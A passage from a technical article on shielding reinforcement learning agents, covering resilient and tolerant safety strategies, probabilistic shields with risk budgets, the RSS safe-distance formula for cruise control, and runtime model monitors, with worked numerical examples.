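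A strategy is k-resilient from a given state if the agent wins every play from there that has fewer than k disturbances. A 1-resilient strategy is an ordinary winning strategy, and a 2-resilient one also wins when there is a single disturbance. The resilience of a state is the highest value that any strategy achieves from it. Neider and colleagues also define two values above all the finite ones, ω for winning despite any finite number of disturbances and ω+1 for winning despite infinitely many. In a safety game, a strategy that achieves ω also achieves ω+1, because a play that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and so after finitely many disturbances.

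The algorithm works backwards, like the solution of the safety game, and gives each state a rank:

- States from which the agent loses without any disturbance get rank 0.
- If a disturbance leads from a state to one with rank k, the state gets rank k+1, unless it already has a lower rank.
- If the environment can use ordinary moves to force the play into states of rank k or lower, the state gets rank k, again unless it has a lower one.
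- The program alternates between the last two steps until nothing changes.

A state's final rank is its resilience, and states without a rank survive any number of disturbances. For a graph with n states, 2n updates are enough. The method needs a finite graph, but *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) studies the same problem for a class of infinite graphs.

In the tank, a disturbance is a second in which the level rises by 3 litres. What matters is the level in whole litres and how much longer the valve has to stay open:

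| Rank | 3 seconds left (opening now) | 2 seconds left | 1 second left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 or more | 96 or more | 98 or more |
| 1 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| 2 | 92 | 94 | – |
| 3 | 91 | – | – |
| No rank | 90 or less | 93 or less | 96 or less |

The state with 97 litres and one second left has rank 1, because a disturbance takes the level to 100. The state with 94 litres and two seconds left has rank 2, because a disturbance leads to 97 with one second left. Opening at 91 can lead to 94 with two seconds left, which gives rank 3. The step for ordinary moves adds no states in this game, because the disturbance step has already ranked every state it would find.

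An agent that opens the valve at 93 litres therefore survives no fast seconds, while one that opens it at 92 survives one, at 91 two, and at 90 three. No more than three fit into the holding time, and the agent can then close the valve at 99 litres and wait, so an agent that opens at 90 in fact survives any number of fast seconds.

These figures assume the worst timing. Opening at 92 fails only if two fast seconds occur during the same opening. If they occur in different openings, the agent can let the level drop in between. Bloem and colleagues describe another definition of resilience that accounts for this. It requires the system to survive k violations between two undisturbed periods, provided those periods are long enough for it to recover.

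In an ordinary safety game, all winning strategies are equally good, whereas resilience ranks them. An engineer who expects fast inflow to be rare could set the threshold at 92 and give up one litre instead of three. This works only if the shield keeps applying its thresholds after a violation, which the 2018 shield does not. The engineer also has to specify what a disturbance can do, but not when it will occur. If the inflow can reach 4 litres per second, one second at that rate is enough to take a tank opened at 92 litres to 100.

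### Which violations it survives

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) computes which changes in the environment an existing controller can tolerate, however often they occur. A deviation is a set of extra transitions added to the environment model, and the controller tolerates it if safety is still guaranteed in the enlarged model. The method finds all the largest tolerated sets. There can be several, because two extra transitions that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

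To find them, the program first adds every possible transition to the environment model and combines the result with the controller and the safety property. It then solves a safety game in which the player may remove added transitions but not original ones. The set of added transitions that remains in a safe solution is a tolerated deviation. The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

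If the tank's shield kept applying its thresholds, it would tolerate a rise of 3 litres from any level up to 92. In the worst case, the level would go from 92 to 95, 97 and 99. It would not tolerate the same rise from 93. The 2018 shield tolerates neither rise, because it lets the agent take any action once such a rise occurs.

Meira-Góes and colleagues applied their method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. In their model, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for an electron beam, presses enter, waits for the "beam ready" message and fires. The machine must not fire X-rays unless a part called the flattener is in place. If the nurse follows this routine, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, are provably safe.

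A proof for the expected environment could not have distinguished the two designs, but they tolerate different deviations. The Therac-20 also tolerates a nurse who types "e", goes back with the arrow key and changes it to "x", because a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-25 lacks the interlock and can fire before the flattener is in place. The researchers then changed the software in the Therac-25 model to ignore keystrokes until the flattener is in position, and the repaired design tolerated as much as the Therac-20.

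Other work uses tolerance as a design goal. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) covers how to synthesize the most tolerant controller for a given property. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses the sets already computed during a controller's synthesis to derive the size of the perturbations it can withstand. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from a specification that no controller can guarantee and look for the weakest assumption that would make it achievable. For the safety part, they remove as few environment moves as possible from the game, and an engineer can then ask whether the real environment ever makes those moves.

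### Violations the shield cannot detect

A fallback, a repair or a margin helps only if the shield's readings are right. A gauge that always reads 5 litres too low is as hard to detect as a stuck one. The shield permits opening at a reading of 93, when the tank holds 98. The readings then rise to 95, 97 and 99, which fits the model, but the true level passes 100 between the readings of 95 and 97.

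Engineers can partly guard against this by including sensor errors in the model. Carr and colleagues do so with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent's observations may not determine the state. Their shield keeps a "belief support", a list of all states the system could be in given every action and observation so far. After each step, the shield computes which states could follow from those on the list and removes any that don't fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe whichever list results.

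If the tank's gauge is accurate to within 1 litre, a reading of 93 means anything from 92 to 94 litres. The shield then blocks opening, because the level could reach 94 + 3×2 = 100. Earlier readings can narrow the range. If the gauge showed 92 a second ago with the valve closed, the level was at most 93 then and cannot have risen since, so the shield can allow opening.

This shield needs no probabilities, but its model must contain every transition that can really occur. Carr and colleagues prove that extra transitions in the model do not make the shield unsafe when the task is only to avoid bad states. Their paper introduces this theorem with the condition reversed, so that every transition in the model must exist in reality. The tank model with an inflow limit of 2 would meet that reversed condition, but the tank would still flood.

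The model must also cover every error the gauge can make. If the gauge is off by 5 litres and the shield allows for an error of only 1 litre, the shield soon drops the true level from its list of possible states. It detects the violation if a reading fits none of the listed states, which leaves the list empty, but a constant error may never produce such a reading.

If the sensor is a neural network that occasionally confuses almost any state with any other, allowing for every possible error makes the list of possible states so long that few actions are safe in all of them. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found the belief-support shield too conservative for some of their test problems, which include an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway.

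Instead, they estimate how often the network makes each mistake. They use labelled examples to calculate an interval for the probability of each observation in each state. The shield then tracks a range of possible beliefs, each assigning probabilities to the states. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is acceptable in the true state meets a chosen threshold under every belief in the range. The method that provably covers all possible beliefs was practical only for the smaller models. A faster, sampling-based version handled larger models but lacks the same guarantee.

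Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee applies if the true error rates lie within the intervals. If the labelled examples represent the conditions of use, the rates lie within them with a chosen level of confidence. If the examples all come from clear days and the aircraft taxis in fog, the rates may lie outside the intervals, and the observations alone may not reveal this.

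## The delivery drone: a worst-case opponent and a probabilistic wind

An engineer can look up a pipe's maximum flow, but wind and other aircraft are harder to bound, so the designer of a drone's shield has to decide how hostile the modelled environment should be. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate two choices in their 2025 article, using a simulated drone that delivers packages across a grid of cells. In one simulation, another drone tries to collide with it. In the other, wind pushes it off course with a fixed probability.

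### A second drone that tries to collide

The learning agent has to fly to a target cell without hitting a building or the other drone. It receives a reward for arriving, a penalty for each collision, and a small penalty for each step. Könighofer and colleagues computed a pre-shield from a safety game in which the other drone may use any of its moves to cause a collision. They used proximal policy optimization to train agents with and without this shield.

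In five training runs, the shielded agent never collided with anything. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time. Avoiding the other drone is the hard part of this task, and the shield handles it, so the agent only has to learn the route. The article shows the unshielded agent's violations only as a curve, on an axis that runs to 1,500.

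The guarantee holds whether the second drone hunts, patrols or hovers, as long as it flies no faster than the model allows.

In a similar test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the opponent followed a fixed patrol route, although the shield's model allowed it to move freely. This made the shield more cautious than necessary, but the shielded agent still quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the patrol and kept getting caught throughout training.

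Like the agents that Carr and colleagues trained, an agent that learns quickly behind a shield may still need the shield afterward. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. They trained one agent with a shield and one without, then had each play 1,000 games. With a shield during play, the two agents won 906 and 913 games. Without it, the agent trained with a shield won 698 and the other won 870. Penalizing the shield-trained agent during training for each blocked action raised its unshielded wins from 698 to 776 at best.

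### When the opponent is too strong

Treating the environment as an opponent works only if the agent can win. If the second drone is faster, it may be able to catch the first from any cell, in which case the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

Rare failures cause the same problem. A sensor might fail once in a million readings, but in a safety game the opponent can make it fail every time. Könighofer and colleagues consider this model too pessimistic to be useful, and a model in which sensors never fail too optimistic.

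Wind causes a milder version of this effect. In one of the paper's examples, a southwest wind can push the drone to the northeast on any step, so cells up to three steps from a building count as dangerous, even if three gusts in a row almost never happen.

Designers can avoid this by adding probabilities to the model and accepting a small risk of a crash. They can then no longer prove that the drone won't crash, and the shield's guarantee depends on how often each event occurs as well as on which events are possible.

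### Replacing the worst reply with an average

A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, written ε. To compute it, let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, for the safest possible behaviour of the agent:

- If s is unsafe, x(s, h) = 1.
- If s is not unsafe and no steps remain, x(s, 0) = 0.
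- Otherwise, x(s, h) is the smallest value of risk(s, a, h) among the available actions a.

The risk of an action is the average over the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

```
risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s') · x(s', h − 1)
permitted(s)  = { a : risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε }
```

Dynamic programming computes the values for one remaining step first, then uses them to compute the values for two steps, and so on. This takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. The safety game's backward computation has the same structure, but it marks each state as dangerous or not instead of giving it a number.

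Suppose a drone has to fly along a wall, and on each step there is a 5% chance that wind pushes it into the wall. With one step to go, the risk of a crash is 5%. With two, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, and with three, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0975, or about 14.3%. A shield with a 10% risk threshold would let the drone start along a two-step wall but not a three-step wall. A shield from a safety game would keep the drone away from both walls.

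The horizon has to be finite because small risks accumulate. An unavoidable hazard of 0.1% per step adds up to about 2% over 20 steps, 63% over 1,000 steps and practically 100% over an unlimited flight, so a shield with an infinite horizon would have to block every action. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

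A shield with too short a horizon misses dangers that take longer to develop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) tested a ten-step horizon in Pac-Man. On a small map with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On the largest map, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead did not keep it from being surrounded.

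Jansen and colleagues set the shield's threshold relative to the risk of the safest action. With their parameter δ at 0.5, the shield permits any action with at most twice that risk. This always leaves at least one action, but it also permits a risk of 80% when the safest action carries 40%. A fixed threshold limits the risk of permitted actions but can rule out every action, so the shield needs a fallback, such as the action with the lowest risk.

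A designer can also combine the two approaches in a stochastic game, which averages over the wind but assumes the second drone makes the most dangerous move available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds reliable algorithms for such games to Tempest, the program that Könighofer and colleagues used to compute their shields.

### Three thresholds in the wind

In the second demonstration, each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The shield looks 20 steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents with shield thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and without a shield.

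The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow passage where it had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk, it took a long detour around them that reduced its reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, as expected, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

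The thresholds help explain these routes. A move that a single gust would turn into a crash has a risk of at least 5%. A threshold of 0.03 therefore blocks it, and a threshold of 0.05 permits it only if no further risk follows. A crash that takes two gusts in a row has a probability of 0.25%, so both shields can permit it. A threshold of 0 rules out any crash that gusts could cause within the horizon, however many gusts it would take.

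Now suppose the wind actually displaces the drone 10% of the time. The shield with a threshold of 0 is as safe as before, because it depends only on which gusts are possible. The shield with a threshold of 0.05 still permits some moves that would end in a crash after a single gust, and the true risk of those moves is 10%.

This error is also harder to detect than the tank's excessive inflow, where one reading could prove the model wrong. A single gust doesn't contradict a model that allows gusts. If the chance of a gust is 10% per step, a 20-step flight has two gusts on average, but about a quarter of flights would have two or more even if the chance were 5%. An operator would need data from many flights to distinguish the two rates.

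### How a 10% limit becomes 34%

Even with the right probabilities, a probabilistic shield may not keep the total risk below its threshold. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent makes four moves, each time choosing between action A, which is safe, and action B, which has a 10% chance of leading to an unsafe state. The specification limits the total risk over the four moves to 10%, so the agent may choose B at most once.

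At the first move, the shield calculates that B carries a 10% risk of a crash if the agent chooses A from then on. The specification allows a 10% risk, so the shield permits B. The same calculation applies at each later move if the agent has survived, so the shield permits B every time. An agent that chooses B at all four moves crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Each calculation is correct. Once the drone has survived the first risk, its remaining risk is only 10% if it chooses B once more. But the specification limits the risk measured from the start, and the shield doesn't account for the risks the agent has already run.

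Könighofer and colleagues consider two alternatives. A shield that never permits B would stay within the limit here, but in other environments the same rule could block every action even though safe policies exist. A shield could also permit B only the first time, but they consider this conservative and hard to compute, and object that it restricts the agent because of risks it has already survived. They therefore choose the shield that permits B every time. Jansen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a series of bad choices, each permitted by their shield, can violate the specification with high probability.

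### Keeping a risk budget

Later shields keep the overall limit by tracking how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number to each state, which they call its safety level. It is the highest probability of a future violation that the agent may still accept, and it starts at the limit in the specification. With each action, the agent also chooses a level for every state that could come next. Two rules restrict these choices:

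- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current level.
- No state's level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. An unsafe state therefore always has level 1.

In the four-move example, the agent starts with a level of 0.1. If it chooses A, it can carry the whole 0.1 forward. If it chooses B, the first rule requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1, where q is the level after surviving. So q must be 0, and the agent can only choose A from then on.

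With a limit of 20%, the agent could choose B and continue with a level of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The level is higher than 0.1 because the remaining 10 percentage points of risk are spread over the 90% of flights that survived. Choosing B again leaves a level of about 0.012, which is too low to choose B a third time with certainty, but the agent may still choose it with a probability of up to about 12%.

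Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules stays within the overall limit during and after training. They also prove that the rules still allow the best policy within the limit if the minimum risks are exact. If the program only approximates these risks, it must not underestimate them. Ordinary value iteration starts at zero and increases its estimates, so stopping it early gives values that are too low. Their program therefore uses a variant that also computes an upper bound.

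The experiments used a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agents kept to them in every environment. These agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly in two grid worlds where the direct route led through lava. Attaching a level to each state makes the learning problem larger, and the proofs require the true probabilities of all safety-relevant events. *ProSh* (2025) adapts the idea to agents without a known model. It uses a budget of expected cost, and its guarantees hold approximately.

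*RECREG* divides the budget among the steps in advance. With a limit of 10% and four moves, each move could get 2.5%. The total then cannot exceed 10%, but this shield would block B every time, even though using B once is acceptable.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a specification allows some risk, there are environments in which any shield that sees only the agent's actions must interfere with some safe policies to keep the risk within the limit. The water tank's shield leaves every safe policy alone and still keeps its limit because it allows no risk.

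In an example like the one in their proof, wind carries a drone to the left or right of a building with equal probability. On each side, one action is safe and another always causes a crash, and the crash probability must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes on only one side is within this limit, but one that crashes on both is not. When a drone on the left is about to crash, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it may interfere with a policy that is within the limit. If it permits the action, it has to block crashes on the right, which interferes with a policy that crashes only there.

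The safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this dilemma because the agent commits before the wind blows. It can assign level 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

Heck and colleagues also built a shield that needs no such commitment. At first, it permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it also permits choices the agent tried to make, if the total risk of everything permitted stays within the limit. They compared it with a classical shield and with one that permits any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's. The table shows the results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. The share of actions each shield permitted is in brackets.

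| Task | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Fixed-margin shield | Shield extended after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 1.0% (79%) |
| Drone delivery, smaller grid | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Drone delivery, larger grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) |

The fixed-margin shield did well on the larger drone grid, but in the other two tasks it blocked nothing and left the risk above the limit. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues was too strict. A risk-free policy exists in each of these tasks, and twice a risk of zero is zero, so their shield permitted no risk.

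### The cost of computing a shield

The number of states grows exponentially for probabilistic shields, as it does for safety games, and leaving out what doesn't affect safety helps here too. Each dot in Pac-Man doubles the number of states, because it is either present or eaten, but the dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch the player. Jansen and colleagues reduced one game from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² by omitting them.

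That is still too many to analyse at once, so they computed the shield separately for each position, ignored ghosts too far away to matter within ten steps, and analysed the remaining ghosts one at a time before combining the risks. The largest map still took almost six hours. Analysing ghosts separately can also underestimate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

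Online shielding computes risks only for situations that the agent is about to face. In the Snake game, a snake can turn only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues' program works out what could happen next and calculates the risk of each turn at the next crossing. When the other snake enters a corridor, the program can rule out the other routes and update the risks.

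They timed 200 such computations at each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, even the slowest took less than a second. At 20 steps, the slowest took about 3 seconds, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so an agent that reaches a decision before the result is ready must be able to wait, as a drone can by hovering but an aeroplane cannot.

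### Models generated from a simulator

Someone also has to write the model, which usually requires knowing a specialized modelling language. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* removes this step for one family of simulated environments. Its MiniGridSafe library extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents. The library translates each environment's definition into a model, and a second library, TempestPy, computes the shield and connects it to the learning algorithm.

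In one test, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of sliding sideways. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls small from the start. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but was still falling into the lava at the end of training.

In these environments, the model is correct by construction because it comes from the same definition as the simulation. For any other environment, users must write the model themselves, and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. The current version also lists every state individually, which limits it to small environments. Its developers plan to add automatic translation for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator. The resulting model would match the simulated robot, but an engineer would still have to check it against the real one.

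## Adaptive cruise control: an assumed braking limit and a monitor that checks it

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it down when the car ahead is slower. In the safety game, the agent drives the following car, the environment drives the lead car, and the agent loses if the two collide. An engineer has to assume a limit on how hard the lead driver might brake, because no simulator supplies the environment model. The proof that the following car is safe holds only while the lead driver stays within that limit.

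### The safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a formula for this game. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated cars that the three developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. For two cars in one lane, the follower must stay far enough behind to stop in time even if the lead car brakes abruptly:

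```
d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)
```

Here v is the follower's speed and u is the lead car's. The follower starts braking after a response time ρ, and until then it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking the model allows the lead car. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the follower's response time is 1 second. The follower may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during the response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the first second, the follower covers up to 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs another 128 metres to stop. The lead car can stop in as little as 56.25 metres, so the gap must be at least 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

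A state of this game is the gap and the two speeds. A follower that brakes immediately needs 112.5 metres to stop, 56.25 more than the lead car, so at these speeds the winning region starts at a gap of 56.25 metres. The formula adds 46.5 metres to allow for one second before the follower reacts. It therefore gives the gap at which a shield can permit every action until the next decision, as the "Permitted from" column does in the table for the car near the edge.

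When the gap is shorter than this, the follower has to brake after the response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that such a car never hits the one ahead, because every dangerous stretch begins at a safe distance and braking ends it without a collision.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that any smaller gap ends in a collision in the worst case.

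An RSS car computes a limit on its acceleration for each nearby car and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their rules so that these limits never conflict, as escapes from separate ghosts in Pac-Man can. For instance, the rules never require a car to speed up because another is approaching from behind, since that could conflict with braking for a third car.

### When the lead car stops dead

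Suppose the lead car hits a boulder and stops on the spot while the follower is keeping the proven distance of 102.75 metres. If the follower accelerates during the response time, it has 71.75 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the wreck at about 21 m/s (76 km/h).

A higher assumed limit reduces the damage but increases the gap that the car has to keep all the time:

| Hardest braking assumed for the lead car | Required gap | Impact speed if the lead car stops dead |
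|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | 24 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 102.75 m | 21 m/s |
| 10 m/s² | 114 m | 19 m/s |
| No limit | 159 m | No impact |

A smaller violation can also cause a crash. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allows 8, the follower needs 114 metres to stop but has 102.75, and it hits the stationary lead car at about 9 m/s.

The outcome depends heavily on the fallback action. The proof assumes that the follower brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and on a dry road it may manage 8 m/s². If it brakes that hard after the same response time, it stops within 95 metres, almost 8 metres short of the wreck. A fallback of "brake as hard as the tyres allow" can therefore prevent a crash that braking at 4 m/s² would not, although the extra braking is not guaranteed.

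### The case for a limit and the case against it

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is invalid if the lead car brakes harder than assumed, but they argue that nobody could drive without such assumptions. With no limit on the lead car's braking, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Other situations have no safe solution. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

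They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one. They base this on the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against other people's mistakes. Regulators would decide what counts as reasonable by setting the parameter values. If every road user kept to these values and responded properly to danger, there would be no accidents.

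Regulators have begun to set such values. *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), a set of slides from a working group of the engineers' association IEEE, quotes a German rule that lets automated lane-keeping systems assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The group then wrote a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, that lists the minimum assumptions a car's safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. The slides define this as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. IEEE extended the standard in 2025 to more lane changes and more types of road user. It also publishes a guide to choosing the values, but notes that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

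Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS in an Intel-funded project. They object that any fixed braking limit may hold most of the time but not always. A car with better brakes, better tyres or even a driver who presses the pedal harder can exceed it. Presenting such a limit as a worst case hides the uncertainty instead of dealing with it.

Their list of possible violations includes the boulder, but also more common events. For example, the lead car may swerve around a stationary vehicle, suddenly leaving the follower with a new lead car that is much too close. This has the same effect as a lead car stopping dead, even if nobody brakes. The follower's own brakes may also be weaker than assumed, for instance because they are hot or wet.

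Choosing cautious values for everything is impractical. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 m/s for different combinations of braking ability. It was 40.5 metres for two cars with good brakes on a good surface, and 727 metres for a follower on ice behind a lead car with excellent grip.

They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow domains, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "possible ice patches", each with its own limits and proof. The car estimates which domain it is in and switches between them. Each proof holds within its domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one.

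Koopman and colleagues also found cases that the original formula does not cover. Its derivation assumes that the lead car can brake harder than the follower, in which case the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. Suppose instead that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead vehicle is a heavy lorry that brakes at no more than 4 m/s². With the other values as before, the formula gives a required gap of zero, because the follower would stop well short of where the lorry stops. But the follower closes in on the lorry by 3 metres during the response time and by another 4.5 metres before their speeds are equal, so it needs a gap of at least 7.5 metres. Their corrected formula gives this figure.

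This dispute is partly about what a guarantee is for. Under RSS, the follower in the boulder case is clearly not at fault, but the passengers still crash at 76 km/h. A company that advertises "provable safety" therefore needs to specify whether it means that its cars won't crash or only that they won't be at fault.

### Turning continuous motion into a finite game

Car following has a simple formula because braking in a straight line is easy to calculate, but most physical systems have no such formula. The backward computation from the first section doesn't work directly either, because distance and speed vary continuously, so the game has infinitely many states.

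The usual solution is to divide the states into a grid of cells and play the game on the cells. Suppose each cell covers 1 metre of gap and 1 m/s of closing speed, and both cars hold their speed for one second. From the cell with a gap of 10–11 metres and a closing speed of 3–4 m/s, the gap shrinks to between 6 and 8 metres, so the environment can move the game to either the 6–7 metre cell or the 7–8 metre cell.

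If the grid includes every such move, a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe for the real motion. But the grid makes the shield more cautious, because after each step the modelled environment may continue from any point in the new cell, including points the car could not have reached.

The hard part is finding all the moves. For systems with complicated equations of motion, whether one cell can lead to another is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. Programs that err on the safe side exist but are slow. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) use simulation instead. They pick evenly spaced points in each cell, simulate each available action from each point for one step, and record the cells in which the simulations end.

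This can miss moves. In the example above, a single simulation from the middle of the cell starts with a gap of 10.5 metres and a closing speed of 3.5 m/s, and ends with a gap of 7 metres. The program therefore records the 7–8 metre cell but not the 6–7 metre one. If the 6–7 metre cell is dangerous, the shield may permit an action that leads directly to it.

Even the simulated system may then not conform to the model, so Brorholt and colleagues claim only statistical safety. They measured it by running the shield with an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent might behave too well to test the shield properly.

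In a simple task where the agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, the rigorous method took 41 hours. Sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid with four points per dimension, and tests found no failures. With a coarser grid and two points per dimension, tests found a failure.

Missing moves can also make a shield appear to exist when it shouldn't. For a voltage converter, one of the test systems, two points per dimension produced a shield on the coarsest grid, but with three or four points the program found enough additional moves to conclude that the starting state was unsafe. The two-point shield still passed a million test runs. A coarse grid exaggerates the danger, which can offset some of the missing moves, but the two errors aren't guaranteed to cancel out.

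In the cruise-control task, the agent must follow another car as closely as possible, and either car may accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. A grid of about 190,000 cells was too coarse, because the program classified the starting state as unsafe. A grid of 1.5 million cells produced a working shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of sample points. The tests found no collisions, which gives a 99% confidence interval of 99.9995% to 100% for the probability of a safe run. At the lower end, about 5 runs in a million would be unsafe.

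The interval measures how much harm the missing moves do in the simulator. Because the same simulator was used to construct the shield and to test it, the interval does not measure how well the simulator matches a real road. For example, neither the construction nor the tests included a lead car that hits a boulder.

Brorholt and colleagues also compared agents that trained with the shield and agents that received it only afterwards. In the second group, the shield often had several safe actions to choose from when it overrode the agent, so the researchers tried different rules for the choice. The cost measures how well the agent performs the task, and lower is better:

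| Agent | Rule for choosing the replacement action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield added after training | Random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Shield added after training | Fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Shield added after training | Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Shield added after training | The agent's own ranking | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Shield present during training | Not needed | 6,912 | – |

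The choice of replacement action hardly affected the cost, but training with the shield reduced it by 39%. An agent that trains without the shield may learn to follow so closely that the shield constantly has to correct it. In every test system, agents without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalties for unsafe behaviour were small, but they also violated the safety rules. Larger penalties reduced the violations but did not rule them out.

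Instead of using a grid, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a short program that imitates the neural network and is simple enough to verify. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the program multiplies the angle and the rotation speed by two fixed numbers and adds the results. A verifier then finds a set of states that the pendulum never leaves while this program is in control. The network may do anything that keeps the pendulum inside this set, and otherwise the program takes over. The set contains only states that this program can handle, so it may be much smaller than the winning region.

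Shields can also handle continuous time. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) computes shields for rules with deadlines by grouping clock readings that satisfy the same constraints, and tests them on a learned controller for a line of cars.

### A monitor that checks every step

All of these shields rely on a model that may be wrong. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, added a component that checks the model while the system runs. They write the model as a small program that repeats two steps. First the controller picks an action from a permitted set, and then the cars move according to differential equations. An engineer uses KeYmaera X to prove that no number of repetitions leads to a collision. A tool called ModelPlex then derives two tests from the model:

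- The controller monitor takes the current state and an action, and checks whether the verified controller could choose this action.
- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the current state, and checks whether the equations can explain the change.

The first test does the work of a pre-shield. The second detects model violations.

The cruise-control model tracks only the gap and the relative speed. The follower may always brake, but it may speed up only if braking at the next decision would still prevent a collision. Suppose it is 20 metres behind the lead car and closing in at 4 m/s. Decisions are one second apart, braking reduces the closing speed by 2 m/s per second, and speeding up increases it by 1 m/s per second. If the follower speeds up, after one second it will be 15.5 metres behind and closing in at 5 m/s. Braking would then use up 6.25 metres of the gap, so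 the controller monitor permits the action. If the gap were 10 metres at the start, only 5.5 metres would be left after one second, so the monitor would block the action.

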